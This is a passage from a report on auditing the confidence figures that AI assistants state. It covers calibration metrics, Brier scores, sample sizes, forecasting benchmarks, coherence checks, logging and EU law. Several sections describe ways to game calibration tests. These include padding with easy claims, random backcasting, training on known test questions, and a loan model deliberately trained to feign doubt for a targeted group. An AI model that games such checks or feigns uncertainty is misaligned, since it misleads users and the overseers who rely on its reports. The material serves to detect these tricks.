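The bottom row resembles a real result. Dai and Wang found that GPT-5.2 most often gave its confidence as 95, and that 85% of those answers were right. Human forecasters can do much better. Foster and Hart reproduce a chart from the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight, which shows that events given a 10% chance happened 9% of the time, across 107,962 forecasts.

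The ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so an assistant that is always ten points too confident gets the same value as one that is always ten points too cautious. Users of these two assistants would make opposite mistakes, as Li and colleagues' experiment with the city photographs showed. A developer that publishes only the ECE therefore leaves out the direction of the error, which users need to know.

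A low ECE can also be almost meaningless when an assistant is usually right. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that a model can get a deceptively low ECE on easy questions by always stating high confidence. If an assistant is right 97% of the time and always states 98% confidence, its ECE is one percentage point, but its numbers don't help anyone find the 3% of answers that are wrong.

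### How grouping changes the result

Suppose an assistant gives 62% confidence on 100 claims, of which 72 are true, and 68% on another 100, of which 58 are true. Each number is off by ten points. But if the checker puts all 200 claims in one group for 60–69%, the average confidence is 65%, the share true is also 65%, and the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero.

Merging groups never raises the ECE, but can lower it when overconfidence in one group cancels underconfidence in another. Every group in the 1,000-claim table is overconfident, so merging them all would leave the ECE at 7.2 points, the difference between the average confidence of 82% and the 74.8% of claims that were true.

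Dai and Wang measured how the grouping of answers affects the expected calibration error (ECE) of GPT-5.2 on a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The ECE was 8.2 points with the confidence scale divided into 10 equal intervals, 9.5 with 15, and 10.2 with 20. It was 5.1 when they instead formed 10 groups with about the same number of answers in each, so the choice of grouping can halve the reported error even when the answers stay the same.

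The ranking of methods may depend less on the grouping rule than the error values do. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) applied five grouping rules to a model's published confidence scores and to two corrected versions of them. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the published scores ranged from 13.3 to 15.6 points across the rules, but it was the highest of the three under every rule, and the same correction always had the lowest.

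Too few groups can hide real errors, but many small groups can make a well-calibrated assistant look poorly calibrated, because chance alone produces gaps between stated confidence and accuracy. If an assistant's "80%" claims are true exactly 80% of the time in the long run, the share of true claims in a group of ten will still differ from 80% by about ten points on average. The average gap is about three points in a group of 100 and one point in a group of 1,000. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses a compromise by Roelofs and colleagues, which adds groups as long as the share of right answers keeps rising from each group to the next.

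Chatterjee and Barber (2026) explain in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* that without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of the ECE, however large the sample. If confidence can take any value, such as 71.3824%, each exact value may occur only once. As with the late passport, one outcome reveals almost nothing about how often claims with that value are true. The checker therefore has to assume that claims with nearby values are true about equally often.

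Chatterjee and Barber propose a measure of calibration that doesn't require grouping the claims. For each claim, they subtract the stated confidence from the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false), so a true claim at 90% gets 0.1 and a false one gets −0.9. They sort the claims by confidence, multiply neighboring differences and average the products. If the assistant is calibrated, the positive and negative products cancel out on average. If it is overconfident at some confidence level, neighboring differences there are both negative on average, so their products are positive on average.

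This measure estimates a squared version of the ECE, so a ten-point gap at every confidence level gives a value of about 0.01. Chatterjee and Barber prove a limit on its sampling error that holds for any data. Under that limit, guaranteeing an error below 0.01 with 95% certainty would take about 93,000 claims, though the actual error would usually be much smaller.

The numbers that models write are much easier to check than such finely graded ones. Dai and Wang's models used only 15 to 28 different numbers each, and the three most common made up 78 to 92% of the total. A checker can give each number its own row, with all the "95"s together, and doesn't have to choose boundaries. The rows for rare numbers will be noisy, but they carry little weight. This shortcut doesn't work for confidence computed from token probabilities.

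### The Brier score

The *Brier score*, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues used to rate models, avoids groups altogether, because it scores each claim separately:

Brier score = average of (stated confidence − outcome)²

A claim stated with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is true and 0.81 if it is false, where lower is better. A speaker gets the best expected score by stating their actual confidence.

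Ash gives every claim 70% confidence, so its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. A fourth assistant, Dogwood, gives half its claims 95% confidence and the other half 45%, and is right at exactly those rates. Like Ash, it is right 70% of the time overall and perfectly calibrated. But its 95% claims score 0.0475 on average and its 45% claims score 0.2475, which average to a Brier score of 0.1475.

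The difference reflects how well each assistant sorts its claims. If an assistant states confidence c for a group of claims, and a fraction a of them are true, the group's average score is (c − a)² + a(1 − a). The first term is the squared calibration gap. The second depends on how mixed the group is, and is zero if the claims are all true or all false. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) calls the averages of these terms over all claims the *calibration score* and the *refinement score*. The split goes back to work by Sanders and Murphy in the 1960s and 1970s.

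| Assistant | Brier score | Calibration score | Refinement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Birch | 0.243 | 0.243 | 0 |
| Cedar | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Dogwood | 0.1475 | 0 | 0.1475 |

Birch has the worst total, but all of it is calibration error, which a developer can remove by converting Birch's numbers. Foster and Hart prove that this can be done before all the outcomes are known. For each new number, a simple program can find the earlier claims that were given the same number and report the share of them that were true instead. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the calibration score.

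A moderate calibration error barely changes the Brier score. If an assistant states 95% confidence and is right 85% of the time, its average Brier score on those claims is 0.1375, and the ten-point error accounts for only 0.01 of that. To find out whether an assistant's stated confidence matches how often it is right, a checker should therefore look at the calibration score separately.

Meteorologists often split the refinement score further, into *uncertainty* minus *resolution*. Uncertainty is the score an assistant would get if it always stated its overall accuracy as its confidence. For all four assistants, that score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Resolution is how much the sorting lowers that score. Ash's resolution is zero, and Dogwood's is 0.21 − 0.1475 = 0.0625, or about 30% of the uncertainty.

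Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) found something close to Ash in an experiment reported in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*. They tested five small Qwen2.5 models, which described their confidence with one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea". They converted the labels to probabilities, recalibrated them, and also measured how often ten repeated answers agreed. On the 842 questions that had every confidence signal, the models were right 28% of the time.

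| Signal | ECE (ten groups) | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated labels | 3.3 points | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Agreement of repeated answers | 6.8 points | 0.064 | 0.147 |

The labels separated right answers from wrong ones only half as well as the repeated answers did. Their ECE was half as large because they stayed close to the models' average accuracy. Always stating 28% would have given a Brier score of 0.202. The labels improved on that by about 15%, and the repeated answers by about 28%.

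The Brier score is also limited because it rewards accuracy as well as good confidence judgments. An assistant that is right 97% of the time and states 97% confidence in every answer scores 0.029, far better than Dogwood, without identifying any doubtful answers. The effect of accuracy also makes scores on different sets of questions hard to compare.

Other proper scoring rules (those that give the best expected score for honest reporting) can also rank assistants differently. Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that a well-calibrated forecaster counts as well calibrated under every proper scoring rule whose penalties have an upper limit. But they give an example of two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one of whom does at least as well as the other on the Brier score but worse on another rule.

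The same can happen with users. The traveler who can pay $60 to avoid a $500 loss should skip express service only if the passport is more than 88% likely to come on time. Suppose a calibrated assistant assigns 87% to three quarters of such claims and 19% to the rest. Its Brier score is 0.123, better than Cedar's 0.15, but neither figure exceeds 88%, so this traveler would always buy express. Cedar assigns 90% to 60% of its claims, and skipping express on those saves the traveler $10 each on average.

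### How many claims a check needs

Suppose a checker wants to know whether an assistant's "90%" claims are really true 90% of the time. The usual approach is a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when they are, and that has an 80% chance (the test's *power*) of detecting an error of a given size. If p is the stated confidence and q is the true rate, the number of claims needed is about

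n = [1.96 × √(p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(q(1 − q))]² ÷ (p − q)²

| True rate of the "90%" claims | Settled claims needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 86 |
| 85% | 316 |
| 88% | about 1,860 |
| 89% | about 7,250 |

To detect an error half as large, a checker needs roughly four times as many claims. Errors are also harder to detect when the stated confidence is near 50%, because outcomes vary more there. It takes about 194 claims to tell a true rate of 40% from a stated 50%.

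Fewer than 100 claims made at 90% confidence are therefore enough to detect the ten-point error that did so much harm in Li and colleagues' experiment. But a developer can't use such a small sample to show that its assistant's confidence levels are accurate to within two points. If claims made at 90% confidence were true 88% of the time, a test of 86 claims would detect the difference only about 12% of the time, so passing the test is weak evidence of good calibration.

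These figures apply to one confidence level. A checker who runs the same test on ten levels has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm even if the assistant is perfectly calibrated, so they should use a stricter threshold for each test.

The formula also assumes that the claims are independent. Sánchez's 41 questions, asked three times each, produced 123 answers, but a model that misreads a document once will probably misread it again. Nor are 20 claims in one answer independent if they all depend on the same mistaken date. A checker who treats such claims as independent will be too sure of the result.

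Grading errors matter more as the sample grows. If a grader rejects one right answer in 40, an assistant whose "90%" claims are true exactly 90% of the time will appear to be right 87.75% of the time. With 1,860 claims, the checker would probably blame the assistant for overconfidence when the grading was at fault. Ghosh and colleagues found errors of this kind when they had people check 200 of their automatic verdicts. Five were wrong, and in all five the program had rejected a right mathematical answer.

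### Why words resist the test

Suppose two assistants adopt NATO's definition of "likely", 60% to 90%. If one assistant's "likely" claims are true 61% of the time and the other's 89%, both meet the definition. But the traveler's expected loss from a late passport is $195 if "likely" means 61% and $55 if it means 89%, so express service at $60 is worth buying only in the first case. If either assistant had said "75%" instead, its record would have shown an error of 14 percentage points.

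A confidence word such as "probably" is even harder to test if it has no definition, because the developer can later choose a definition that fits the outcomes. The Brier score can't be calculated either, because it needs a number for each claim. Even without definitions, a checker can test whether the words are in the right order. Claims marked "almost certainly" should be true more often than those marked "probably".

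Another approach is to ask readers what the words mean and score their readings. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) represents the confidence in an answer as a spread of readings, with an average and a measure of how closely readers agree. Its method considers the whole answer instead of looking up each word, because phrases such as "I think" and "probably" can occur together and depend on context. The experiments used language models instead of human readers.

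Checking the average reading against the outcomes works much as it does with numbers, but the average hides how far readers differ.

Yeh and colleagues therefore add a penalty that also depends on how closely readers agree. A wrong answer gets a larger penalty if readers agreed that it was probably right. This is a reasonable measure of how surprised the audience will be, but it rewards ambiguity. Suppose readers put two phrases at 80% on average, but they largely agree on the first and are split between near 0% and near 100% on the second. For a wrong answer, the formula gives a penalty of about 1.9 for the first phrase and 0.9 for the second. For a right answer, the penalties are about 0.12 and 0.09. The ambiguous phrase gets the lower penalty either way, so a developer who trained an assistant on this measure alone could teach it to be vague.

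### Groups hidden by the average

Suppose an assistant gives 80% confidence to 1,000 claims, and 800 are true. Its confidence matches its accuracy overall, but the match can hide errors within each language. Suppose 800 of the claims were in English, and 85% of those were true, while 200 were in Hindi, and 60% of those were true. The stated confidence was then 20 points too high for the Hindi claims.

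Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, studied this problem in predictions about people, such as whether they will repay a loan. A bank could give every member of a disadvantaged community the same low estimate, the community's average repayment rate. The estimate would be perfectly calibrated for the community as a whole, but the bank would refuse loans even to members who were very likely to repay.

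Their remedy, *multicalibration*, requires good calibration at every stated probability within every group in a large collection. The groups can overlap, so the same claim could count in the Hindi, medical and long-conversation groups.

The collection can't include every possible group. Once the outcomes are known, anyone can pick out the "80%" claims that turned out false and complain that the assistant was right on none of them. Only a forecaster who was never wrong could pass that test. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine an auditor who finds a group that did better than predicted and has to decide whether the algorithm was at fault or the people were lucky. They hold the algorithm responsible only for groups that someone could have identified beforehand from the available data with limited computation. An auditor can therefore group claims by language or subject, but not by whether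 they turned out false.

Correcting the errors in these groups doesn't require giving up accuracy. A program can look for a group whose numbers differ from the true rate, shift them toward that rate, and repeat until it finds no more large errors. In the example, changing 80% to 85% for English and 60% for Hindi lowers the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.15. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that such corrections can make any predictor multicalibrated without increasing its squared error.

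Checking calibration separately for many groups takes many more claims. Ten subjects, five languages and five confidence levels make 250 groups. To detect errors of about ten percentage points in each group, the checker needs 86 settled claims per group, or 21,500 in total. Even if the assistant is perfectly calibrated, about 12 of the 250 tests will raise a false alarm at the 5% level. The checker should therefore choose the groups in advance, or use new claims to confirm the result for any group that appears miscalibrated.

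### Passing without knowledge

A good calibration record doesn't prove that an assistant knows which of its claims are doubtful. An assistant can get one by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every claim. It can also hide overconfidence on hard claims by adding easy ones. Suppose it has said "90%" on 100 hard claims, and only 70 were true. If it then says "90%" on 200 trivial claims, such as that Paris is in France, 270 of its 300 claims will be true, which is exactly 90%. Checking the hard claims separately would reveal this. So would the Brier score, for which lower is better. The score is 0.09 for these claims, but would have been 0.07 if the assistant had said 70% on the hard ones and 100% on the easy ones.

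Both tricks require some knowledge, if only of one's own accuracy or of which questions are easy. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster can be calibrated without any such knowledge, as long as it may choose its numbers partly at random. Their method brings the stated probabilities as close as desired to the actual frequencies in the long run, whatever the outcomes are.

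Foster and Hart's 2021 paper gives a simple version of the method. The forecaster keeps a tally for each number it uses. Suppose it has said "60%" for 50 claims, of which 33 were true, 3 more than the expected 30. It has said "70%" for 40 claims, of which 26 were true, 2 fewer than the expected 28. For the next claim, whatever it is about, the forecaster says "60%" with probability 0.4 and "70%" with probability 0.6.

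A true claim adds to the surplus if the forecaster said "60%" but reduces the shortfall if it said "70%". A false claim has the opposite effects. The forecaster chose its probabilities of saying each number so that these effects nearly cancel out on average, whether the claim is true or false. Unless some number has no error, there is always a neighboring pair like this, because claims given 0% can only produce a surplus and claims given 100% can only produce a shortfall. With numbers in steps of ten points, a slight variant of this method keeps the long-run ECE to five points or less.

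The forecaster has to choose at random. If the forecaster followed a fixed rule, an opponent who knew it could make each claim true when the stated confidence was below 50% and false otherwise, so the record would be badly calibrated. Foster and Hart call the method "backcasting" because it repairs the past record and predicts nothing.

A chat assistant is unlikely to do this by itself, since it rarely gets feedback on whether its earlier claims were true. But a developer that collects outcomes could run such a program between the model and the user. The result is mainly a warning about what calibration can prove, though other tests have the same weakness. Olszewski (2015), in *Calibration and Expert Testing*, surveys results showing that someone who knows the test but nothing about the subject can pass many tests that a true expert would pass. But not all tests can be passed this way. Olszewski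 and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, constructed one that accepts the true expert and that someone ignorant of the subject can't reliably pass.

A more practical answer is to use the Brier score. Foster and Hart's *Calibeating* describes a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days, and another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has 0.25. A forecaster can bring the calibration score close to zero by tallying past errors, but can't tell rainy days from dry ones that way. Foster and Hart conclude that experts should be judged by the Brier score and not by calibration alone.

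A score of 0.21 could be excellent on very unpredictable questions and poor on easy ones, so it has to be compared with something. The overall accuracy can serve as a baseline, as it did for Ghosh and colleagues' labels, but a rival's score is a better one. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, show that the impossibility results for a single expert no longer hold when a tester can compare two experts, one of whom knows the true probabilities. This suggests having several AI assistants state their confidence in the same claims, so that differences in question difficulty can't explain differences in their scores.

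Even this comparison can't show why an assistant's numbers are uninformative. If Dogwood's developer made it attach "70%" to every claim, it would remain perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score would rise from 0.1475 to 0.21, the same as Ash's. Dogwood could still distinguish its doubtful claims from its safe ones, which Ash can't do, but the two assistants' stated numbers and outcomes would be identical. An auditor would need other evidence to tell them apart, such as the models' internal signals or their answers to repeated questions.

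## What would an outside auditor need?

Calibration tables and Brier scores require a list of claims already known to be true or false. To build that list from a deployed assistant's conversations, someone has to extract the claims, find out which were true, and show that nobody selected them to improve the result. An outside auditor has to do this while the company holds most of the evidence.

### What to record when the assistant answers

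Suppose an assistant tells a traveler on 17 May that a new passport has about a 70% chance of arriving before a flight on 14 June. An auditor needs five things on record to score that statement.

| Record | In the passport example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The exact claim | A standard renewal, applied for on 17 May, arrives by 13 June | "In time" can't be checked by someone who doesn't know the flight date |
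| The confidence, as worded | "about 70%" | Someone can turn "probably" into a convenient number after the event |
| The model version | The dated version and its settings | Errors in two versions can cancel out |
| The prompt and tools | Hidden instructions, the conversation so far, any web page the assistant looked up | The auditor can't tell whether the model, an instruction or an outdated page caused an error |
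| The time | 17 May, 14:05 | Nobody can show that the answer came before the outcome |

An auditor needs to know which version of the assistant made each claim, a detail that is easy to overlook. Suppose claims given 80% confidence were true 90% of the time under an old version and 70% of the time under its replacement. If the log holds equal numbers of each, 80% of the claims were true overall, so the assistant looks well calibrated even though the current version is overconfident. *Beyond Calibration* (2026), a test of one commercial model, lists among its limitations that it covered only one version of a closed service, which can change.

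The log should also include answers without a number and questions the assistant declined to answer. Otherwise a developer could make the record look better by having the assistant give percentages only for easy questions. Someone also has to divide each answer into claims before the outcomes are known, because a paragraph about passports may contain six claims and only one percentage.

A developer that keeps its own log could also edit it. One safeguard is to publish a hash of each day's log. Changing any entry afterwards would change the hash, so the auditor could use the published hash to confirm that the log hasn't been edited since.

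Complete logs are a privacy problem, since people tell assistants about their illnesses, debts and travel plans. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organizations to collect only the personal data they need for their purpose and to delete it when they no longer need it, whereas an auditor would like to keep everything until the outcome of the last claim is known. Removing names helps only partly. "Your biopsy next Tuesday will probably be benign" is still personal without a name, and removing the conversation around it also removes the instructions that may have shaped the number.

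In *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks*, Luo, Ma and colleagues (2026) study a related kind of audit, in which an outsider checks an AI agent's actions before the agent carries them out. They warn that sending interaction histories to an auditor may expose users' data. In their design, the auditor's software works on encrypted data and a separate trusted system makes the final decision. The encrypted check reached the same decision as an unencrypted one in every case they measured. An audit of confidence can't work entirely this way, because someone usually has to read a claim to find out whether it was true.

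### Which claims ever settle

Facts with reference answers are the easiest to check. The auditor can look up the passport office's processing time, as long as they use the time the office quoted on the day the assistant answered. Forecasts can be checked on a set date, if someone has defined in advance what counts. For example, if a courier finds nobody at home on 13 June and takes a passport to a depot, whether it has arrived depends on the definition.

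Experts must grade professional judgments, such as "this rash is probably eczema", and their mistakes distort the record just as automatic graders' mistakes do. If experts give the wrong verdict on one claim in ten, claims that are true 95% of the time will appear to be true only 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1). It helps to have several experts grade each claim without seeing the assistant's confidence. Comparing their grades also shows how often they disagree.

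An auditor can't score opinions ("Lisbon is more charming than Porto") or vague claims ("it could take a while"), because no outcome would show whether they were right. Some precise claims can't be scored either, such as "if you pay for express service, there is a 95% chance that it will come within a week" when the traveler doesn't pay.

The claims whose outcomes become known may not be representative. Suppose the assistant tells each of 1,000 travelers that their passport has a 70% chance of arriving on time, and 700 passports do. Half of the 300 travelers whose passports come late return to complain, but only a tenth of the others report back. The developer hears about 150 failures and 70 successes, so the observed success rate is about 32%, even though the 70% estimate was perfectly calibrated. If the developer used a "thank you" button instead of a complaint form, the observed rate could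 be too high. The remedy is to draw a random sample of claims when the assistant makes them and follow up on every claim in the sample, including those whose outcomes are tedious to establish.

### Forecasting benchmarks

Forecasts are the clearest case for an audit, because nobody can leak answers that don't exist yet. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark with a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions that have no known answer when forecasters submit their probabilities. Some are "market" questions from prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket. The others are "dataset" questions, which software generates from sources such as Yahoo! Finance and Wikipedia. According to the research group Epoch AI, the system collects questions and outcomes every night and issues new rounds on a rolling basis.

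The leaderboard uses a version of the Brier score that is easier to read. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define it in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as (1 − √Brier score) × 100%, so always answering 50% scores 50% and perfect forecasts score 100%. When they introduced it, superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) scored 70.6% (a Brier score of about 0.086) and the best AI systems scored 67.9% (about 0.103).

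By July 2026, AI systems had nearly closed the gap with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. Cassi AI's system, which led the ranking, also placed above superforecasters on market questions.

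For the human side of that comparison, the institute extrapolates from superforecasters' predictions it last collected in 2024, and it acknowledges that this becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the baseline is frozen. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer, but the objection is sound. The institute planned to collect new human predictions in autumn 2026.

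Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a similar result from a contest between bots and current human forecasters. Ten professional forecasters at Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935). Four of the professionals still outscored every individual bot.

These results show that AI systems can state useful probabilities about the future, but are weaker evidence about chat assistants. Cassi's system breaks a question into parts, searches for current information and combines several models' forecasts, whereas a traveler gets one answer from one model. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialized systems, but considers it an open question how well forecasting skill carries over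 to less traditional questions, such as conditional forecasts.

Even here an auditor has to wait for questions to resolve. A new system gets a preliminary ranking once at least 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, typically after about ten days, and a place on the main leaderboard after 50 days. The institute considers the early rankings robust. But Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) points out that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary board in March 2026, and only one of them still did in April, after more questions had resolved.

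### A fixed test or real conversations

An auditor can write or buy a fixed test set of questions with known answers and put them to the assistant. This costs little, exposes no user's data, and lets the auditor compare rival assistants on the same questions. But the questions may have little to do with what people ask. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) criticizes the live forecasting benchmarks for this, since they include questions on chess players' ratings and podcast rankings. An assistant that is well calibrated on those questions could still be badly overconfident about medicines.

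A developer can also train for a test it knows. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on about a year of old ForecastBench questions to revise the forecasts of a system built on GPT-5.1. This lowered the Brier score by 9.3% on later questions from the same benchmark. They kept the training and test periods apart, so the gain is real, but the experiment does not show whether it would extend to questions about passports or rashes. A less scrupulous developer could train on the test questions themselves if the auditor reused them.

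A model can also score well on market questions by copying the market prices it is shown. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. An auditor would learn nothing from such forecasts about the model's confidence on a question that has no market.

Sampling real conversations avoids these problems, since it captures the questions users ask and the hidden instructions and model version behind the answers. But it is slow, and most of the sampled conversations can't be used. Suppose an auditor draws 10,000 conversations, one in 20 contains a numeric confidence statement, and the auditor can establish whether the claim was right in two fifths of those. That leaves 200 claims across all confidence levels. With these, the auditor might detect a ten-point error at one or two levels, but couldn't check Hindi or medical questions separately.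 The developer may also have replaced the model before the last claim can be checked.

Combining real conversations with newly written questions is probably the most practical approach. The auditor could sample real conversations to learn what people ask, write new questions in the same proportions with answers that can be looked up, and submit them through the ordinary app so that the developer can't easily recognize the test. Following a smaller sample of real claims to their outcomes would show whether the new questions give about the same result. Writing new questions for every audit would limit what a developer gains by training on old ones.

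### Checks that need no answers

An auditor can find some errors before the outcomes are known. If an assistant gives a 60% chance that a passport will come in time and, in another chat, a 50% chance that it won't, the two numbers add up to 110% and can't both be right. If the assistant bet according to those numbers, a trader could sell it a ticket on each outcome, one for 60 cents and the other for 50 cents, with the winning ticket paying $1. The trader would collect $1.10 and pay out $1 whether or not the passport came in time. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a *Dutch book*, and they call probabilities *coherent* if they don't allow one.

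*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into ten tests. In one, the probabilities a model gives to a claim and its negation should add up to 100%. In another, the chance of a postal strike, multiplied by the chance of a late passport if there is a strike, should equal the chance of both. Answers count as a failure if they are at least as inconsistent as giving 50% and 60% to opposite outcomes. OpenAI's o1-mini, then a leading reasoning model, failed the negation test on 58% of questions taken from forecasting websites.

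They also compared these failures with the models' later Brier scores. On questions from forecasting websites, poor scores correlated with failures on both the strike-type test (0.92) and the negation test (0.60). On questions written from news articles, the correlation was 0.71 for the strike-type test but −0.36 for the negation test, so models that contradicted themselves more on the negation test were, if anything, more accurate. The negation test, which is the simplest check, is therefore a poor substitute for checking forecasts against outcomes.

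An auditor should also put related questions to a model in separate chats, because that is how users ask them. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, put related forecasting questions to three models, either in separate chats or all in one. In separate chats, the answers were incoherent in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. In a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro was incoherent in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one, presumably because the models could see their earlier answers and adjust.

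Newer models do better when the prompt contains all the evidence. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven models short records, such as an inspection log for a faulty machine, and asked for the chance of an outcome, then for the component probabilities from which it can be calculated. Potash asked each question in a separate chat, and the models passed the simple checks almost everywhere. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct answer differed on average by less than two percentage points from the figure calculated from the components.

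Potash's records came with exact correct answers, so contradictions could be compared with actual errors. In every model, direct answers with large contradictions were 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as those with almost none. Part of this difference is unavoidable, since two figures that are far apart can't both be near the truth. An auditor can still use contradictions to decide which claims to investigate first, but can't tell from them which figure is wrong. In Gemini 3.8 Flash it was mostly the direct answer, and in Claude Haiku 5.5 it was mostly the one assembled from pieces.

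Coherence varies far more between models than accuracy does. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about the next day's return on various stocks and calculated the largest profit a trader could guarantee by betting against their numbers. This profit ranged from 0.2% to 20% of the amount staked, while Brier scores, which measure accuracy, ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. More coherent models were generally also more accurate. For the model they studied most closely, irrelevant details in the prompt could increase incoherence about tenfold.

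Passing the checks proves little, because answers that convey nothing about the question can also pass. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the negation test. *Beyond Calibration* gives a similar example for three-way questions, where a system that answers 1/3 for every option and 2/3 for every "not this option" satisfies every rule tested.

Making forecasts coherent doesn't reliably make them more accurate, either. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions and found no dependable gain in accuracy. Yuan and colleagues compared two ways of making forecasts perfectly consistent. Adjusting them mathematically improved the Brier score by 2.8%, while asking a language model not trained for the task to reconcile them worsened it by 4%. The model they trained themselves left some contradictions but improved the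 score by 9.3%, and most of that gain disappeared when it wasn't given the reasoning behind the original forecasts. An auditor should therefore treat a failed coherence check as evidence against the numbers, and should still compare numbers that pass with actual outcomes.

### Proving calibration without revealing the model

Auditors don't want to take a company's word for a result, but companies are unwilling to hand over their models. A *zero-knowledge proof* is a cryptographic procedure that lets one party convince another that a statement about some data is true without revealing the data. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) uses one to prove that a hidden model is well calibrated.

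Researchers worried that institutions could feign doubt. A lender that wants to avoid certain applicants could have its model label them "uncertain" and send them into a tedious review, without ever rejecting anyone. To show this was possible, the researchers trained a loan model to lower its confidence for applicants under 35 with poor credit scores who wanted money for home improvements. Its accuracy stayed at about 92%, so an audit of accuracy would have found nothing. But its calibration error rose from 0.9 to 2.9 points, and at the targeted confidence level the gap between confidence and accuracy was 11 points.

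In one procedure, the company first commits to a model, so it can't swap in another during the audit. The auditor supplies reference cases with known answers, and the company runs the model on them and proves that each output came from that model. The protocol then builds a reliability table comparing stated confidence with actual accuracy. The auditor never sees the table and learns only whether every gap is below an agreed limit. The procedure would catch overconfidence just as well as feigned doubt.

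The proof covers only the kinds of cases in the reference set. When Rabanser and colleagues removed more and more of the targeted group from that set, the manipulation became much harder to detect. The auditor also needs assurance that users get the model the company committed to.

The computing time and data transfer that the proofs require are the larger obstacle for chat assistants. On a laptop, the proof took 0.42 seconds per loan applicant but an estimated 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per photograph for a model that guesses ages from faces. At that rate, 1,000 photographs would take almost four days. A chat assistant runs a far larger network once for every token it writes, and the method has not been shown to work at that scale. The proofs also dealt with probabilities that classifiers computed directly, whereas a chat assistant writes a confidence figure such as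 "70%" as part of its text.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets record-keeping and accuracy requirements only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically, and Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. None of the three articles mentions calibration or the confidence a system states to its users. A provider could plausibly comply without recording any of those confidence levels, and it could delete the log of a one-year forecast after six months, before the outcome is known.

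Most everyday questions to a chat assistant also fall outside these rules. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III. The duties could therefore apply to a model in a tool that screens job applicants, but not to the same model when it answers a question about passports.

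The duties don't apply yet either. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, as the law firm Steptoe explains, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. The amendment changed more than dates, so a provider should check the current consolidated text before relying on the 2024 wording. Most of the Act's general transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026, but they concern matters such as telling people they are dealing with an AI.

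### What each kind of access allows

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a report on outside assessment of safety and security at leading AI companies, distinguishes several levels of assurance and types of access. The main differences for confidence statements are as follows.

| What the auditor has | What the auditor can conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The public chat window | Whether the numbers were calibrated on the auditor's questions at that time, and whether they contradict each other | Which model version answered, and how it does on users' questions |
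| A fixed model version and many repeated queries | The same for a known version, and whether its stated confidence matches how consistently it answers | The effect of the instructions in the real app |
| A random sample of complete logs | Calibration in real use, for claims that settle | Calibration on claims that never settle |
| The model's internal signals | Whether the model has information about its errors that its numbers leave out | How users' questions turn out, without logs |
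| A cryptographic proof | That a hidden model met a limit on the reference cases | Anything the reference cases don't cover |

Repeating the same queries may be enough to distinguish Ash from a Dogwood whose developer makes it write "70%" on every claim. If Dogwood gives the same answer 19 times out of 20 on the claims it usually gets right, and varies its answers on the rest, the auditor can tell that it has a usable signal and that the developer is withholding it. If its wrong answers are as consistent as its right ones, the auditor would need the internal signals to find out whether Dogwood has a usable one.

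## Why do tests and raters reward sounding sure, and can grading change that?

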